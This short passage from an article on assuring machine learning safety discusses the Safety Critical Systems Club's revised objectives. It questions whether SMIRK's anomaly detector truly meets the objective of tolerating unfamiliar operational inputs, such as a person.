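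After feedback from several projects that applied the previous version, the Safety Critical Systems Club clarified the wording of that platform objective and found it could then drop the next one. Even so, it says the objectives rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use".

Another objective is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." SMIRK has an anomaly detector for this purpose, so a reviewer with only a checklist might mark the objective as met, but one who also asked for the argument would want to know what happens when the unfamiliar input is a person.
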